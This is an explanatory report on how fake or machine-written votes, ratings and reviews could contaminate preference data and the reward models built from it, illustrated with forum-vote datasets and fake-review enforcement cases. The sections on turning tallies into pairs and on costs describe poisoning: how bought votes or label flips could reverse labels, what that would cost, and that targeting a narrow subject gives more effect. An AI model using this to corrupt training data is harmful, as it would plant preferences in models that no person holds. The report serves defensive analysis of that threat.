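# Synthetic ratings and reviews as a threat to preference data used in AI training

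## Preference data, reward models and synthetic ratings

Preference data are records of which of several options people prefer. Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems collect them because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They train their models on these records so that the models produce the kind of response people have preferred.

Some of the human judgments used to train AI systems come from workers whom companies hire. Others come from the public, as votes on forum answers, star ratings, product reviews or thumbs-up clicks on chatbot replies. A synthetic rating is a rating, vote or review that is made wholly or mainly by a machine but is recorded as a person's judgment. Language models make such ratings easy to produce. If enough of them get into a training set, the resulting AI system may learn preferences that no person holds.

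### From a comparison to a score

The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the one somebody preferred. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of his online course on training language models. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than long ones. The other vaguely attributes the color to light, the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the first, and that choice becomes one item of training data.

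Developers ask annotators to compare answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. But the resulting label carries little information. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the chosen response need only be better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text, adds that annotators work under time pressure and may reward confidence in a wrong answer, and it treats this as a weakness of the whole approach.

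Honest judges often disagree. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, but they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. An unusual vote is therefore weak evidence of fraud.

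A reward model turns these pairs into scores. It is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number for any response. To connect the numbers to the labels, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If response A has the score rA and response B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The gap between the scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a judge picks A. If 75 people out of 100 prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1, and the gap is the logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. Equal scores mean an even split, and a 90% preference needs a gap of about 2.20. Only the gap affects the probability, so scores of 1.10 and 0 give the same probability as scores of 101.10 and 100. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a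 proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

Training computes the probability that the current scores give to each recorded label, uses its negative logarithm as a penalty, and adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. With a gap of 1.10 in A's favour, a label for A adds a penalty of about 0.29 and a label for B about 1.39. The formula has no term for who supplied the label or why. Adding 50 false votes for B to the 75 to 25 split above makes the tally even and lowers the gap that best fits that pair alone from 1.10 to zero. A real reward model fits many thousands of pairs at once, so a false label's effect depends on the other pairs as well.

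### How training uses the pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model in place of a human judge. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contract labelers and trained a reward model on the labelers' rankings. Then they had the language model answer more prompts, scored each answer with the reward model, and used a reinforcement-learning algorithm to make high-scoring answers more likely. They subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned starting point, because a reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data. Labelers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But an error in the reward model spreads to the answers it scores during reinforcement learning, which no labeler ranked.

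Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the best solution to the RLHF problem, including the drift penalty. In that solution, a response's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model, times a constant that sets the strength of the penalty, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger weight the more the model's current ranking contradicts the label. A false label that contradicts the rest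 of the data therefore gets a large weight, at least at first.

DPO removes a training stage, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that, like RLHF, it has no theory of whose preferences count. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model followed the preferences of their own labelers and researchers rather than broader human values. When developers collect judgments anonymously from the public, they may not know who the judges are or whether they are human.

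### Fake, synthetic and polished reviews

Regulators define a fake review by the experience behind it, though people often use the term interchangeably with "AI-written review". Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, describes a fake review as one that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". In the United States, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) covers reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product, and reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience. The law firm FBT Gibbons, in *FTC's New Rule on Consumer Reviews*, notes that the ban applies whether a human or an AI system produced the review.

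Experience and wording can therefore vary separately:

| | A person chose the words | A machine chose the words |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine experience** | A hotel guest types an account of her stay. | The guest writes rough notes, and a language model turns them into smooth prose (an AI-polished review). |
| **Fake experience** | A seller pays someone to type fifty reviews of a product under different names. | A language model describes a stay that never took place, and a script posts it from an invented guest's account. |

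The fifty reviews, an example from the FTC, are fake but need not be synthetic, since people can write them without a machine. The polished review expresses a real guest's judgment, but a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text may well flag it. FTC staff advice on testimonials, which are endorsements used in advertising, supports treating that review as genuine. Under this advice, a business may supply the text of a customer's testimonial if it has a reasonable basis for believing the text is truthful about the customer's experience.

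AI tools used to polish reviews can also invent details. A guest who types "nice hotel, five stars, write me a review" may get back a paragraph praising a breakfast she never ate. Her stay and rating are real, but the paragraph misdescribes the stay. The stars still show whether she liked the hotel, but anyone training a model on the reasons people give for liking hotels would be using reasons that an AI made up.

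According to FTC staff, the American rule concerns what happened to the reviewer and does not cover false opinions. A buyer who used a blender, disliked it and said he liked it has not broken the rule. But preference training uses the opinion expressed in a rating, so a lawful review can still train a model on a false preference.

Many ratings, such as a star score, an upvote or a click on one of two answers, contain no text, so AI-text detectors can't check them. Anyone checking such a rating has to look at the account behind it, the time it arrived and the other votes around it. During the FTC's rulemaking, a review platform argued that ratings without text were virtually useless to consumers and deserved separate treatment. The FTC refused because consumers do rely on them and on the averages that include them. For AI training, they are arguably more important than written reviews, since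 the label on a preference pair is itself just a choice between two answers.

### Where contamination enters

Contamination can enter preference data through the text being judged, the label, or the identity of the judge. Text is the least straightforward of these because the responses compared in RLHF normally come from a language model, and everyone involved knows it, so machine authorship alone is not a defect. It becomes a defect when a dataset presents the text as human. For example, a bot might post a forum answer under a person's name, and real readers might vote it up. Their votes are honest, but a developer would be wrong to treat the answer as a sample of what people write.

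A preference label can be false even when the text it rates is fine. For example, a script may vote for the worse of two good answers written by people. A real account holder may also sell her vote, which produces a false label without any automation. Reversing the label on an existing pair, known as a label flip, also produces a false label.

False identity is a separate problem because it can distort preference data even when every label is sincere. Suppose one man prefers answer A and votes for it from a hundred accounts. Each vote reflects his real preference, but his opinion is counted a hundred times, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the extra votes into a larger score gap. Security researchers call such accounts sybils.

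Labels that developers openly get from an AI system are not part of this threat, though machine-learning papers often call them "synthetic" too. *ToolRM* (2025), a paper on reward models for software tools, lists human annotation and synthetic generation as two ordinary ways to obtain preference pairs. *RIVAL* (2025), on machine translation, states that its use of "RLHF" includes feedback from models. Rafailov and colleagues describe one common arrangement, in which people write a set of criteria and a language model applies them to produce the labels. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data because it is so expensive to collect, and that the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown.

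AI-generated preference labels may be poor, but a developer who chose the AI judge knows which model it is and what instructions it had, can compare a sample of its judgments with human ones, and can discard the labels if they aren't good enough. A developer who believes the labels came from people has no reason to make these checks. Openly using AI labels is a design choice, and it becomes contamination only if someone later passes the labels off as human.

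### From a false rating to a changed model

A suspected synthetic rating threatens an AI system only if it is synthetic, survives the platform's filters and the developer's own cleaning, is used in training, and changes the trained model.

Suppose a site holds a million votes, of which 100,000 are synthetic, and its filters remove 80,000 of those and no genuine ones. The 20,000 that remain make up about 2.2% of the site's votes. If a developer draws 5% of a training set from a representative sample of those votes, roughly 0.1% of the training set will be synthetic votes from the site. If these were scattered at random, their effect would probably be negligible compared with the ordinary disagreement among honest judges. If they all favoured one company's products, or one answer to a question that few other pairs address, the effect could be much larger.

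Evidence that answers one question does not necessarily answer the next. In its 2024 rule, the FTC concluded that fake reviews are prevalent, citing court cases, platforms' own statistics and reports that generative AI makes fakes easier to write. This evidence concerns shopping sites, and it only partly answers the first question because people write many of those fakes. The third question often has a reassuring answer. Lambert writes that professional workforces currently produce the datasets for the most popular language models, and a fake restaurant review has no obvious way to affect rankings made by hired contractors.

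Some developers do train on the public's votes. In *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba's Qwen team, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired two answers to the same question and labelled the one with more net votes as preferred.

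## How public votes and ratings become training data

WorldPM followed earlier attempts to teach models preferences from forums. Researchers at Anthropic did so in 2021, and academics have trained models on Reddit votes since 2023. Forums store a vote tally for each answer, not preference pairs, so whoever builds the dataset has to decide when a difference between two tallies means that people preferred one answer. That decision also determines how many false votes it would take to change a label.

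### From tallies to pairs

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each StackExchange answer a score:

score = log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

An answer with a negative tally scored −1. The team then sampled two answers with different scores from each question and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. The scale is logarithmic, so each further point takes about twice as many votes as the one before. Answers with 100 and 110 upvotes both score 7 and cannot be paired, but an answer with one upvote scores higher than an answer with none. Acceptance by the questioner raises the score about as much as doubling the votes.

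This gave 5.8 million pairs. The team made another 1.1 million from Reddit by pairing comments on the same post and treating the one with more upvotes as better. They used only about fifty subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that they considered good. They also removed comments from bots, but could do this only for bots that somebody had recognised.

Anthropic first trained models on these pairs, then on a much smaller set of comparisons made for the purpose. When that smaller set held only 500 pairs, models with more than about a billion parameters did significantly better if they had first trained on a mixture of StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia data. The advantage was smaller with 5,000 pairs.

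Raw upvote counts favor early comments, which have longer to collect votes. Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues corrected for this when they built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) in early 2023. It holds 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits on subjects such as cooking, physics and legal advice. They counted a comment as preferred only if it appeared later than its rival and still scored higher. They left out pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher, because its lead may only reflect longer exposure. Both comments also needed at least one more upvote than downvotes, and the post itself needed a score of at least 10. One line of the dataset's documentation reverses the timing condition, but the documentation's introduction and the time difference recorded for each pair support the version given here, as does *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*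 (2024), which trained reward models on the data.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler rule for WorldPM. They treated any difference in net votes as a preference and counted the questioner's acceptance as one more upvote. The table applies all three rules to the same invented answers, assuming no downvotes, no accepted answer and a popular post.

| Upvotes, earlier answer | Upvotes, later answer | Anthropic's StackExchange rule | SHP | WorldPM |
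|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | later preferred | no pair | later preferred |
| 12 | 10 | earlier preferred | no pair | earlier preferred |
| 100 | 110 | no pair | later preferred | later preferred |

Under WorldPM's rule, a one-vote lead produces the same label as a thousand-vote lead. To test whether small leads are meaningful, Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs with different vote gaps. Models trained on gaps of one or two votes did worse on one benchmark than models trained on gaps of eleven or more (79.9% against 85.2%), better on another (75.2% against 71.1%), and about the same on the other three. They concluded that the size of the gap hardly matters. When votes are honest, this is useful because most StackExchange replies get fewer than ten upvotes, and requiring a larger gap would discard much of the data. But under WorldPM's rule, one or two bought votes could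 also create or reverse a label.

Other researchers do use the margin. Stanford's documentation suggests training only on pairs where the preferred comment scored at least twice as high as the other, since those are a stronger signal. *VPO* (2024) describes a training method that converts the two SHP scores into a target probability instead of a yes-or-no label, so a narrow lead affects the model less than a wide one. With either approach, someone would need more votes to plant a strong preference than under WorldPM's rule.

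Earlier votes can influence even honest voters. Reddit shows the current score to anyone about to vote, and Stanford's documentation cites evidence that a high score attracts more upvotes. It warns that the labels may differ from what the same users would have chosen without seeing the score. It also notes that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, Western and English-speaking.

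SHP is still in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes training on four of its subject areas and then evaluating the results with SteamSHP, a preference model that SHP's creators trained partly on SHP. The same Reddit votes therefore helped shape both the training and the evaluation. If some of those votes were false, a model that learned from them could receive a higher score as a result. A successor dataset, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds StackExchange and has more than a million examples.

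### What votes taught Alibaba's models

Wang and colleagues compared three forums before settling on StackExchange. They took 800,000 pairs each from StackExchange, Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set, and measured how often it picked the better of two responses in five benchmarks. Guessing would score 50%. In a further experiment, they kept only the Quora and StackExchange pairs whose label agreed with an existing reward model.

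| Benchmark (% correct) | Reddit | Quora | Quora, filtered | StackExchange | StackExchange, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 55.1 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 63.5 |
| PPE-Objective | 59.4 | 57.7 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| RMB | 59.5 | 66.1 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| RewardBench | 77.0 | 69.0 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| RM-Bench | 60.7 | 60.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 73.5 |

PPE-Human consists of the public's choices between chatbot answers. PPE-Objective contains right and wrong answers to questions with a known solution. RMB relies mainly on GPT-4's judgments, with some human checking. The other two combine chat, code, safety, and either reasoning or mathematics.

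StackExchange data gave the best results on every benchmark. Filtering changed those results little but raised Quora's to about the same level. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter quality control on StackExchange. That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a forum's moderators do some of an AI developer's data cleaning for free. The difference is not clear evidence of fraud, though, because Quora voters may simply favor different answers from those the reward model used for filtering scored highly.

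When the team trained a new model only on the discarded StackExchange pairs, those the reward model disagreed with most strongly, the new model picked the right response on RewardBench 15.8% of the time, far worse than guessing. It had learned a consistent preference, almost exactly the reverse of the one learned from the retained pairs. Wang and colleagues took this as a reason not to filter at all. They consider the apparent contradictions genuine human preferences, and think filtering would only teach a new model the old one's preferences. Their argument depends on people having cast the votes. Filtering by agreement with a reward model can't test this, because it would keep a bought vote for a good answer and discard an honest vote for an unpopular one.

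Preferences learned on one subject also carried over to others. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board did about as well on the five benchmarks as one trained on the whole site. This helps anyone short of data, but false votes on one board might also affect a model's judgments on other subjects, which the experiments did not test.

For the full experiment, the team trained models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on all of their roughly 15 million StackExchange pairs. What more data bought depended on the kind of test:

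- On adversarial tests, which set a sound answer against one that was off topic, incomplete or contained a planted error, models of every size steadily improved as the data grew.
- On objective tests, with answers that can be checked, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion model improved on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest did not improve on any.
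- On subjective tests, which ask which response people or GPT-4 liked better, more votes brought no improvement, and sometimes the models got worse.

Training on millions of opinions helps a model to recognise errors but not to predict opinions, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to style. Early in training, the model learned that longer answers tend to win. It was right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won and on only 57% of the others. With more data it relied less on length, but public voters and GPT-4 still favoured long, heavily formatted answers, so its agreement with them fell. Correcting for style made little difference on a test set built by trained annotators following strict guidelines. The team also suspected that the preferences of forum users and chatbot users conflict in other, unidentified ways.

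Votes were again most useful where better comparisons were scarce. The team fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on smaller preference datasets, starting either from WorldPM or from an ordinary language model. With 7,000 comparisons, starting from WorldPM raised accuracy on a test of polished but wrong answers from 78.9% to 86.6%. With 800,000 comparisons from another collection, it raised accuracy only from 83.4% to 85.7%. A developer who can afford plenty of vetted comparisons gains less from forum votes and presumably has less reason to risk using them.

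In their last experiment, the closest to a commercial model, Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's own preference data, starting one of them from WorldPM. They then used each to train the company's QwQ-32B model by reinforcement learning. Starting from WorldPM raised scores on in-house tests by 7.9 points for code, 5.0 for instruction following, 4.6 for creative writing, 2.3 for mathematics and 1.1 for open-ended questions. The paper reports gains of 4% to 8%, which matches only the first three. On public benchmarks, the gain was about two points on one and almost nothing on two others. Still, the votes of StackExchange users had measurably changed how a large commercial developer's model behaved, even after two further stages of training. False votes could do the same if there were enough of them and they were biased in the same direction.

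### The age of the data

The amount of machine-written text in a forum dataset depends heavily on when its builders collected it. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Anthropic's pairs predate that release, and SHP includes only posts made before 2023, although comments and votes could still arrive on those posts until the researchers copied them. Wang and colleagues, who published in May 2025, give no date for their StackExchange data and describe no step to remove AI-written answers. If the data runs up to 2025, it could include more than two years of answers that people pasted from chatbots.

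Honest votes on machine-written answers would still be usable as labels. Such answers do more damage when a dataset uses authorship to decide which text is better. In one experiment, Askell and colleagues kept the better Reddit comment from each pair, replaced the worse one with text from a language model, and automatically labeled the human comment as better. On two of their tests, this worked better than pairing two human comments. Today some of the comments would be machine-written, so the same method would sometimes label one machine's text as better than another's without any person having compared the two.

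An early cutoff date keeps out most chatbot text, but it doesn't filter out false votes. A script can click an upvote arrow without a language model, and people could buy votes long before 2022.

### Votes that choose the text, and stars that label it

Before preference training, a language model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, and votes have helped choose those documents too. OpenAI's researchers built WebText, the collection used to train GPT-2 (2019), from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's name for net votes. They used karma as an easily collected sign that someone had found the page worth reading. Votes used this way only help select pages and don't teach the model that one answer is better than another. Three votes are easy to fake, but faking them would add only one document to a collection of about eight million.

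Developers of code-writing models have tried the same thing with GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark or endorse a project. In *SantaCoder* (2023), the BigCode project kept only files from projects with at least five stars, and the model trained on them wrote worse code, for reasons unrelated to fraud. A developer who takes that result seriously will give stars little weight, so faking them would give an attacker little influence over the training data.

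Product reviews and star ratings, the usual subject of news stories about fakes, mostly train other kinds of systems, such as recommender systems. A recommender system predicts how much a customer will like something she has not tried, often from the ratings of customers whose past ratings resemble hers. If a fake account copies the ratings of ordinary shoppers and then gives one blender five stars, the system treats it as a customer with similar tastes, and the false rating directly affects what real people see.

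Sentiment models, which classify text as favourable or unfavourable, are trained on reviews, with star ratings as ready-made labels. A widely used set of 50,000 film reviews from IMDb counts seven or more stars out of ten as positive and four or fewer as negative. Fake reviews do less harm in this use. A ten-star rave by someone who never saw the film is still a correct example of positive writing, because the model only has to learn which wording goes with which rating.

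Review text can also reach chatbots through the general web crawls that supply much of their pretraining data. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate this text, including any star ratings, which are treated as text rather than as scores. Many fake reviews praising a brand might still make the model more likely to praise it, but through repeated text rather than the Bradley–Terry formula.

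### What has replaced public votes

Most of the comparisons used to train current chatbots come from sources other than forum votes, partly for a technical reason. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* explains that comparisons work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, which practitioners call "on-policy" data. Each model has its own habits and mistakes, and judges can correct only the ones they see. Forum answers are written by strangers, so they cannot meet this condition even when the votes are honest. Developers can use them to start training a reward model, as Anthropic and Alibaba did, but still need judgments of their own model's output.

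Developers usually buy preference data. Lambert describes a small contract as one of about $500,000 over six weeks. The developer and the vendor agree on long written instructions, the data arrive in weekly batches, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones because of poor quality. This arrangement keeps strangers from using scripts to submit ratings. The hired raters could still hand the work to a chatbot, but the developer can complain to the vendor. NVIDIA has released some datasets made by human annotators, including *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), so teams without such a budget need not depend on upvotes.

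AI feedback has also replaced some human judgment, and it is common enough that the two have become hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues list UltraFeedback among their "human preference datasets", although its scores come from GPT-4, as *VPO* notes.

For some tasks, developers can label answers without collecting votes, so false votes can't affect the labels. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution, or run code against its tests. Lambert gives another example, a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer can run the model with and without the letter requirement, and label the poem written with it as preferred.

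Rules now grade mathematics and code, searches help check facts, and comparison with a reference answer covers some other objective tasks. Wang and colleagues write that such methods have greatly reduced the need for reward models on objective tasks, but they call reward models indispensable for subjective ones, such as judging whether a story is moving or a reply has the right tone. False preferences are hardest to recognise on these subjective tasks, because no test can show that somebody was wrong to like a poem in the way that a test can expose a vote for broken code.

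So the exposure has narrowed but not disappeared. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on models trained mainly for reasoning, still includes a reward model fitted to human preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. Its developers built that reward model on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a finished chat model from Alibaba. Building on a finished model is common and saves a lot of work, but developers who do it inherit whatever the earlier model learned from data they may never have seen, and vetting their own comparisons doesn't check that data.

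### What developers disclose

Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the training process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The makers of closed models have even less reason to publish theirs. Many chatbots also ask users to give a thumbs-up or choose between two answers. According to Lambert, whether developers train on these responses or only use them to compare models varies by application.

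WorldPM is unusual in how much its makers disclosed, but the experiment on QwQ-32B does not establish whether Alibaba used such a reward model in a product. Wang and colleagues say that AI developers have rarely made effective use of forum votes at scale, which supports the view that exposure is currently low. They regard the unused votes as a missed opportunity, call their own 15 million pairs modest, and name other forums and social media as untapped sources. They would also like models to learn more from the choices people make naturally and less from deliberate labelling by a small number of annotators. If other developers agree, more training data will come from places where nobody checks who is voting.

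## How synthetic reviews are made, sold and prosecuted

Businesses already buy fake reviews to win customers on sites where anyone can post. None of the cases described here involved an attempt to influence an AI system. But someone paid to post a restaurant review could also be paid to vote on a forum answer, so the prices and penalties in this trade give a rough idea of what it would cost to corrupt public preference data.

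### A review service in Singapore

On September 30, 2026, the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore announced its largest fake-review case to date by number of businesses involved. According to The Business Times' *45 businesses, fake review provider taken to task over fabricated online reviews* (2026), the marketing company Reputifly ran two websites, BuyReviewSG and GetReviewSG, that supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses. The service began in or before 2023 and covered Google, Facebook, Tripadvisor, Yelp, Trustpilot and the online marketplace Carousell.

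AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that the service sold packages for S$139 to S$219 (Singapore dollars). Generative AI wrote the reviews, drawing on the client's existing four- and five-star reviews. The company recruited people on the messaging app Telegram and paid them to post the reviews. Clients managed their ratings on a dashboard. If a platform took reviews down, the company replaced up to 30% of the order.

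People posted these machine-written reviews, so a platform searching for automated accounts might have found nothing unusual. The text resembled the writing of satisfied customers because it came from their reviews. A model trained on such text would learn from the same customers' praise several times, under different names.

The replacement guarantee shows that the company expected platforms to remove some of its reviews. On an order of 20 reviews, it would have replaced at most six. This limit protected the company, so it isn't an estimate of how many reviews platforms caught.

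The first phase of the investigation covered the supplier, Reputifly, and 47 of its clients. Forty-five of the clients admitted buying reviews and agreed to stop, remove the fakes, and display an apology online and at their premises for six months. The other two refused the Commission's terms and remain under investigation. Reputifly's director admitted aiding and abetting the clients, promised to stop and apologise, and volunteered to give the proceeds to charity. A second phase is examining the remaining clients and other businesses that may have bought fake reviews.

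Some of the fake reviews stayed online even after the confession. On the day of the announcement, four fake reviews of Harmony Funeral Care, one of the clients, were still visible although the company had reported them to the platforms, according to AsiaOne's *Businesses apologise after consumer watchdog uncovers fake review operation* (2026). The company had posted public replies explaining that the reviews did not reflect genuine customer experiences, but a program that collected only the star ratings would miss those replies.

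An earlier Singapore case came to light more easily. *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025), released by the same Commission under its former abbreviation, CCCS, describes how a car-care business posted fake five-star reviews under real customers' names for two years. One customer complained after finding a review she had never written, and the Commission then confirmed with seven others that reviews in their names were fake. People paid to post reviews have no such reason to complain, so the cases that reach regulators through angry customers may be the clumsier ones.

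### What fake reviews do for a seller

Economists measured the effects of bought reviews on Amazon before ChatGPT existed. Between October 2019 and June 2020, they sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers. The assistants picked posts roughly at random and traced about 1,500 of the advertised products to their Amazon pages. The economists could then see which sellers were buying reviews and roughly when each began and stopped. For comparison, they followed 2,714 competing products from the same search results.

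The market was large and easy to find. In 2020 the economists counted about 23 active Facebook groups on an average day, with about 16,000 members each. Sellers posted 568 requests per group each day, or about 13,000 across all groups. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

Most sellers paid reviewers by refunding the price of the product once a five-star review appeared. For about 15% of products, they added a commission averaging $6.24. Because the reviewer had bought the product through Amazon, the site correctly marked the review as a verified purchase, but this did not show that the rating was sincere.

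After recruitment began, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20, but some of those sales were the reviewers' own purchases, and sellers also cut prices and advertised more during the same weeks. To isolate the effect of the reviews, the economists used a period when Amazon abruptly and temporarily changed its policy on deleting reviews. They concluded that rating manipulation has a large causal effect on sales.

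The higher ratings began to slip about two weeks after recruitment started, and once it stopped, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Products ended up with worse ratings than before their sellers bought any reviews. The youngest products had the sharpest rise in one-star reviews. If sellers had been using fake reviews to get good new products noticed, honest buyers should have kept the ratings high. The economists concluded that most sellers who bought fake reviews were selling low-quality goods.

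Honest buyers eventually contradicted the fake reviews, which helps anyone training a recommender system on Amazon ratings. Amazon also deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, against 23% on competing products, but the median deleted review had been up for 53 days. A dataset copied during those weeks would contain the bought praise and miss many of the later complaints, and Amazon's deletions would not correct it.

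The trade in reviews has continued since language models arrived. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers still using Facebook to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. It also describes specialised websites that coordinate people or bots, and reports of Canadian professional practices paying for positive Google reviews.

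### What a language model makes cheaper

The text of a hundred-word review now costs little more than a tenth of a cent to generate, even at $10 for a million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. The economists noted that Amazon was more likely to filter out reviews by low-paid foreign workers with limited English. With language models, suppliers can now give fluent text to people who could not have written it, which widens the pool of possible posters.

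Someone still has to post each fake review. CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026) identified six businesses that had used two suppliers of fake reviews, among them a law firm, a funeral home and a private investigator. Rahman's video report for CNA, *Inside Singapore's fake review trade* (2026), found listings offering S$1 to S$2 per review. This is less than the S$5 in the first report's title, and may be what a poster earns rather than what a client pays.

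Other costs depend on the platform. A verified Amazon review requires a purchase, and products in the economists' sample cost $33 on average. Google doesn't require a receipt for a restaurant review. Sellers in the Facebook groups also wanted reviewers with established American accounts and a history of reviews. A language model can help fill a new account with plausible posts, but it can't change the date the account was created.

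Generating text cheaply does not lower the price of an upvote, because the main expense is an account that the site will allow to vote. Suppose an attacker could buy votes at S$5 each, the price CNA reported for a review. Two votes would reverse a one-vote lead and therefore the label under WorldPM's rule, so reversing a thousand such labels would cost S$10,000. Many companies could afford that, but a thousand pairs would be only about one in 15,000 of those in WorldPM's collection. An attacker would have more effect for the same money by concentrating on a narrow subject.

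### American enforcement and the Rytr case

The FTC's 2024 rule on reviews allows the agency to seek civil penalties in federal court. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) puts the maximum at $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each of 100 fake reviews as a separate violation, a seller could owe up to $5.3 million, far more than the reviews cost. The penalties deter sellers less if they think the FTC is unlikely to catch them. In December 2025 the agency sent warning letters to ten companies, based on consumer complaints and information from the companies. The letters contained no finding that any recipient had broken the rule.

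Lawsuits and settlements followed the 2024 rule. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), a May 2026 survey of cases under the rule, includes a consent order against TruHeight. That month the FTC also announced a suit against Premium Home Service, which has allegedly operated since at least 2018 under scores of invented company names. The agency says the company made up five-star reviews to dilute real customers' one-star reviews. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026), which Illinois joined, relies partly on the rule. If the allegations are true, the false reviews had years to spread into other people's datasets before any court considered them.

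Sellers can also distort ratings by suppressing negative reviews. Newsroom America reported that the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims about suppressed negative reviews, shipping promises and supply chains. Because the settlement covered all of these claims, the sum does not show what suppression alone would cost. A dataset built from the reviews left after suppression would be biased even if real customers had written them all.

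The FTC's case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, concerned whether supplying the text of reviews was itself unlawful. In September 2024, the agency accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive, and of unfairly offering a tool that could produce many reviews without regard for accuracy. According to Rytr's records, some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews. The company settled, and a December 2024 order banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

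A year later, under new leadership, the FTC withdrew the order. The White House had told the agency to reconsider past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The commissioners wrote in their *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that a supplier may be liable if it provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. They found that the 2024 complaint had established none of these. Rytr's tool had a legitimate use in drafting reviews for people to edit, and nobody had alleged that users had published any of the false drafts. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had argued in a 2024 dissent that the case against Rytr would apply equally to makers of pencils and printers.

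The argument is convincing for a hotel guest who wants help with her prose, but less convincing for a user who generates thousands of reviews, since few people have that many experiences to describe. However, the original complaint did not trace those reviews to any website, and banning one company's review feature would have achieved little when any general chatbot can write the same text. The withdrawal would not obviously protect a service like Reputifly. Its director recruited and paid the people who posted the reviews, so he could hardly have claimed not to know how clients would use them.

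The FTC continued to pursue fake reviews after it withdrew the Rytr order. Reed Smith, another law firm, noted that the agency announced its ten warning letters about half an hour after the withdrawal. The FTC now targets businesses that use false reviews, or suppliers with reason to know about the deception, rather than makers of writing tools.

### Britain, Italy and Canada turn to the platforms

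Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act places more of the burden on the sites that publish reviews. Since April 2025 it has banned businesses from submitting or commissioning fake reviews, and it requires those that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can itself decide that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys cites a CMA estimate that online reviews may influence up to £23 billion of British consumer spending a year, but notes that much of that spending probably has nothing to do with fakes.

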